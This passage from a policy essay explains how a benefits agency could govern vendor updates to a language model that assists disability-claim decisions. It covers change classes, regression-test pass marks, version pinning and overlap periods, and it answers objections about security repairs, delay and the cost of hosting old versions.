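The agency could not copy the FDA's list of specific modifications, because it does not know what the vendor will change. It could instead sort changes into classes. Schnurr proposes that EU regulators distinguish changes to the model, to the system around it, to its safeguards, and to human oversight. For the disability model, the agency might use these classes:

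| Change | What must happen before it affects claims |
|---|---|
| A server patch, with the same model and filters | Staff record it and run a quick check |
| A new filter or new hidden instructions | Staff retest the claims it is most likely to affect |
| A new model for the same task | Staff run the full regression test, and the official signs again |
| A new task or a new group of claimants | The agency completes a new impact assessment |
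| An urgent security repair | The vendor installs it, and the agency holds claims or decides them by hand until staff have tested it |

Each class that involves testing also needs a pass mark, which the official should set before the vendor announces a successor.

The agency should also control when it switches model versions, where it can. If its own software specifies the version in every request, staff can leave that setting unchanged until the official has signed. They can also turn off automatic upgrades if the cloud host allows it.

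Whether the old and new versions overlap depends on the vendor, but an agency can ask for an overlap in a new contract or when it negotiates an extension. GSA's March 2026 draft clause proposed thirty days for a major version. An agency can use a short overlap well if it has its test claims, examiners and pass marks ready before the notice arrives, rather than spending much of the month looking for old claims.

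An agency can also refuse an update more easily if it can change vendors. M-25-22 tells agencies to pay attention to data portability and interoperability to avoid depending on a single vendor. The benefits agency could run its regression test on a second company's model once a year. If its current vendor's next model then failed the test, the agency would already know whether it had a workable alternative.

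Even with all of this, the agency would have no regulator like the FDA, so the same office might choose the classes, write the pass marks and decide that the new model has met them. Having the independent reviewer approve the rules and see the results would help, even without a veto.

### Objections

#### Vendors cannot test every customer's use

A company that sells one language model to thousands of customers can't test it on every task they give it. Schnurr thinks such companies may be unable even to monitor all the ways customers use their systems. This is a good objection to making OpenAI or Anthropic certify that each new model handles disability claims properly. The companies don't have the claims, and they don't know the agency's eligibility rules.

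But an agency can test its own use if the vendor names the version, gives notice and keeps both models available for a while. The FDA and EU rules similarly require a company that builds a medical device or a recruiting tool on someone else's model to show that its own product works. The benefits agency is more like that company than like the model's developer, so it is reasonable to expect the agency to do the testing.

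#### Waiting can leave a security flaw open

An urgent repair should not have to wait for a full test. The agency can let the vendor install it immediately but delay relying on the repaired model.

The simplest option is to hold new claims until staff have run the test. A two-day delay matters little if a disability decision normally takes months. If the agency can't wait, examiners could decide claims from the full file. That would add half an hour per claim, or about 500 examiner hours over two days, which is expensive but possible for a short time. Neither option suits a floodgate control system, which needs a tested manual fallback.

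Vendors may describe ordinary upgrades as security repairs to avoid the wait. The agency could require a short explanation of the flaw and apply the full test to any other changes included with the repair.

#### Testing delays improvements too

Waiting for approval delays the benefits of a better model. If the successor would raise agreement with examiners from 90% to 93% and the agency takes a month to accept it, the agency would get about 300 more wrong recommendations than if it switched immediately. Schnurr similarly warns that an overly broad rule in EU law could discourage companies from improving their systems.

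The agency can't know that the new model is better until it has tested it, so some delay is unavoidable. It can limit the delay by giving staff a deadline. Ten working days would probably be enough if the test was ready and most recommendations stayed the same. The plan should also say what happens if staff miss the deadline. Keeping the old version is the safer default while it remains available, but the agency should not delay a better model because of a failure to schedule a meeting.

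#### Old versions cost money to host

The vendor has to pay to keep an old model running, but an agency that saved the model's outputs at approval has less need for the old model. Its staff have to run it only to compare both versions on new claims and to continue deciding real claims during the test.

A short overlap is clearly practical, since Microsoft already offers about thirty days in its government cloud. The difficult case is when the successor fails and the agency wants to keep the old version for another six months. The vendor may reasonably charge for that, or refuse if few other customers still use the model. But the 5,000 extra hours needed each month to decide claims by hand would cost the agency $300,000, at $60 an hour in pay and benefits. The agency could therefore afford to pay quite a lot for an extension, provided the old version had no serious security flaw.
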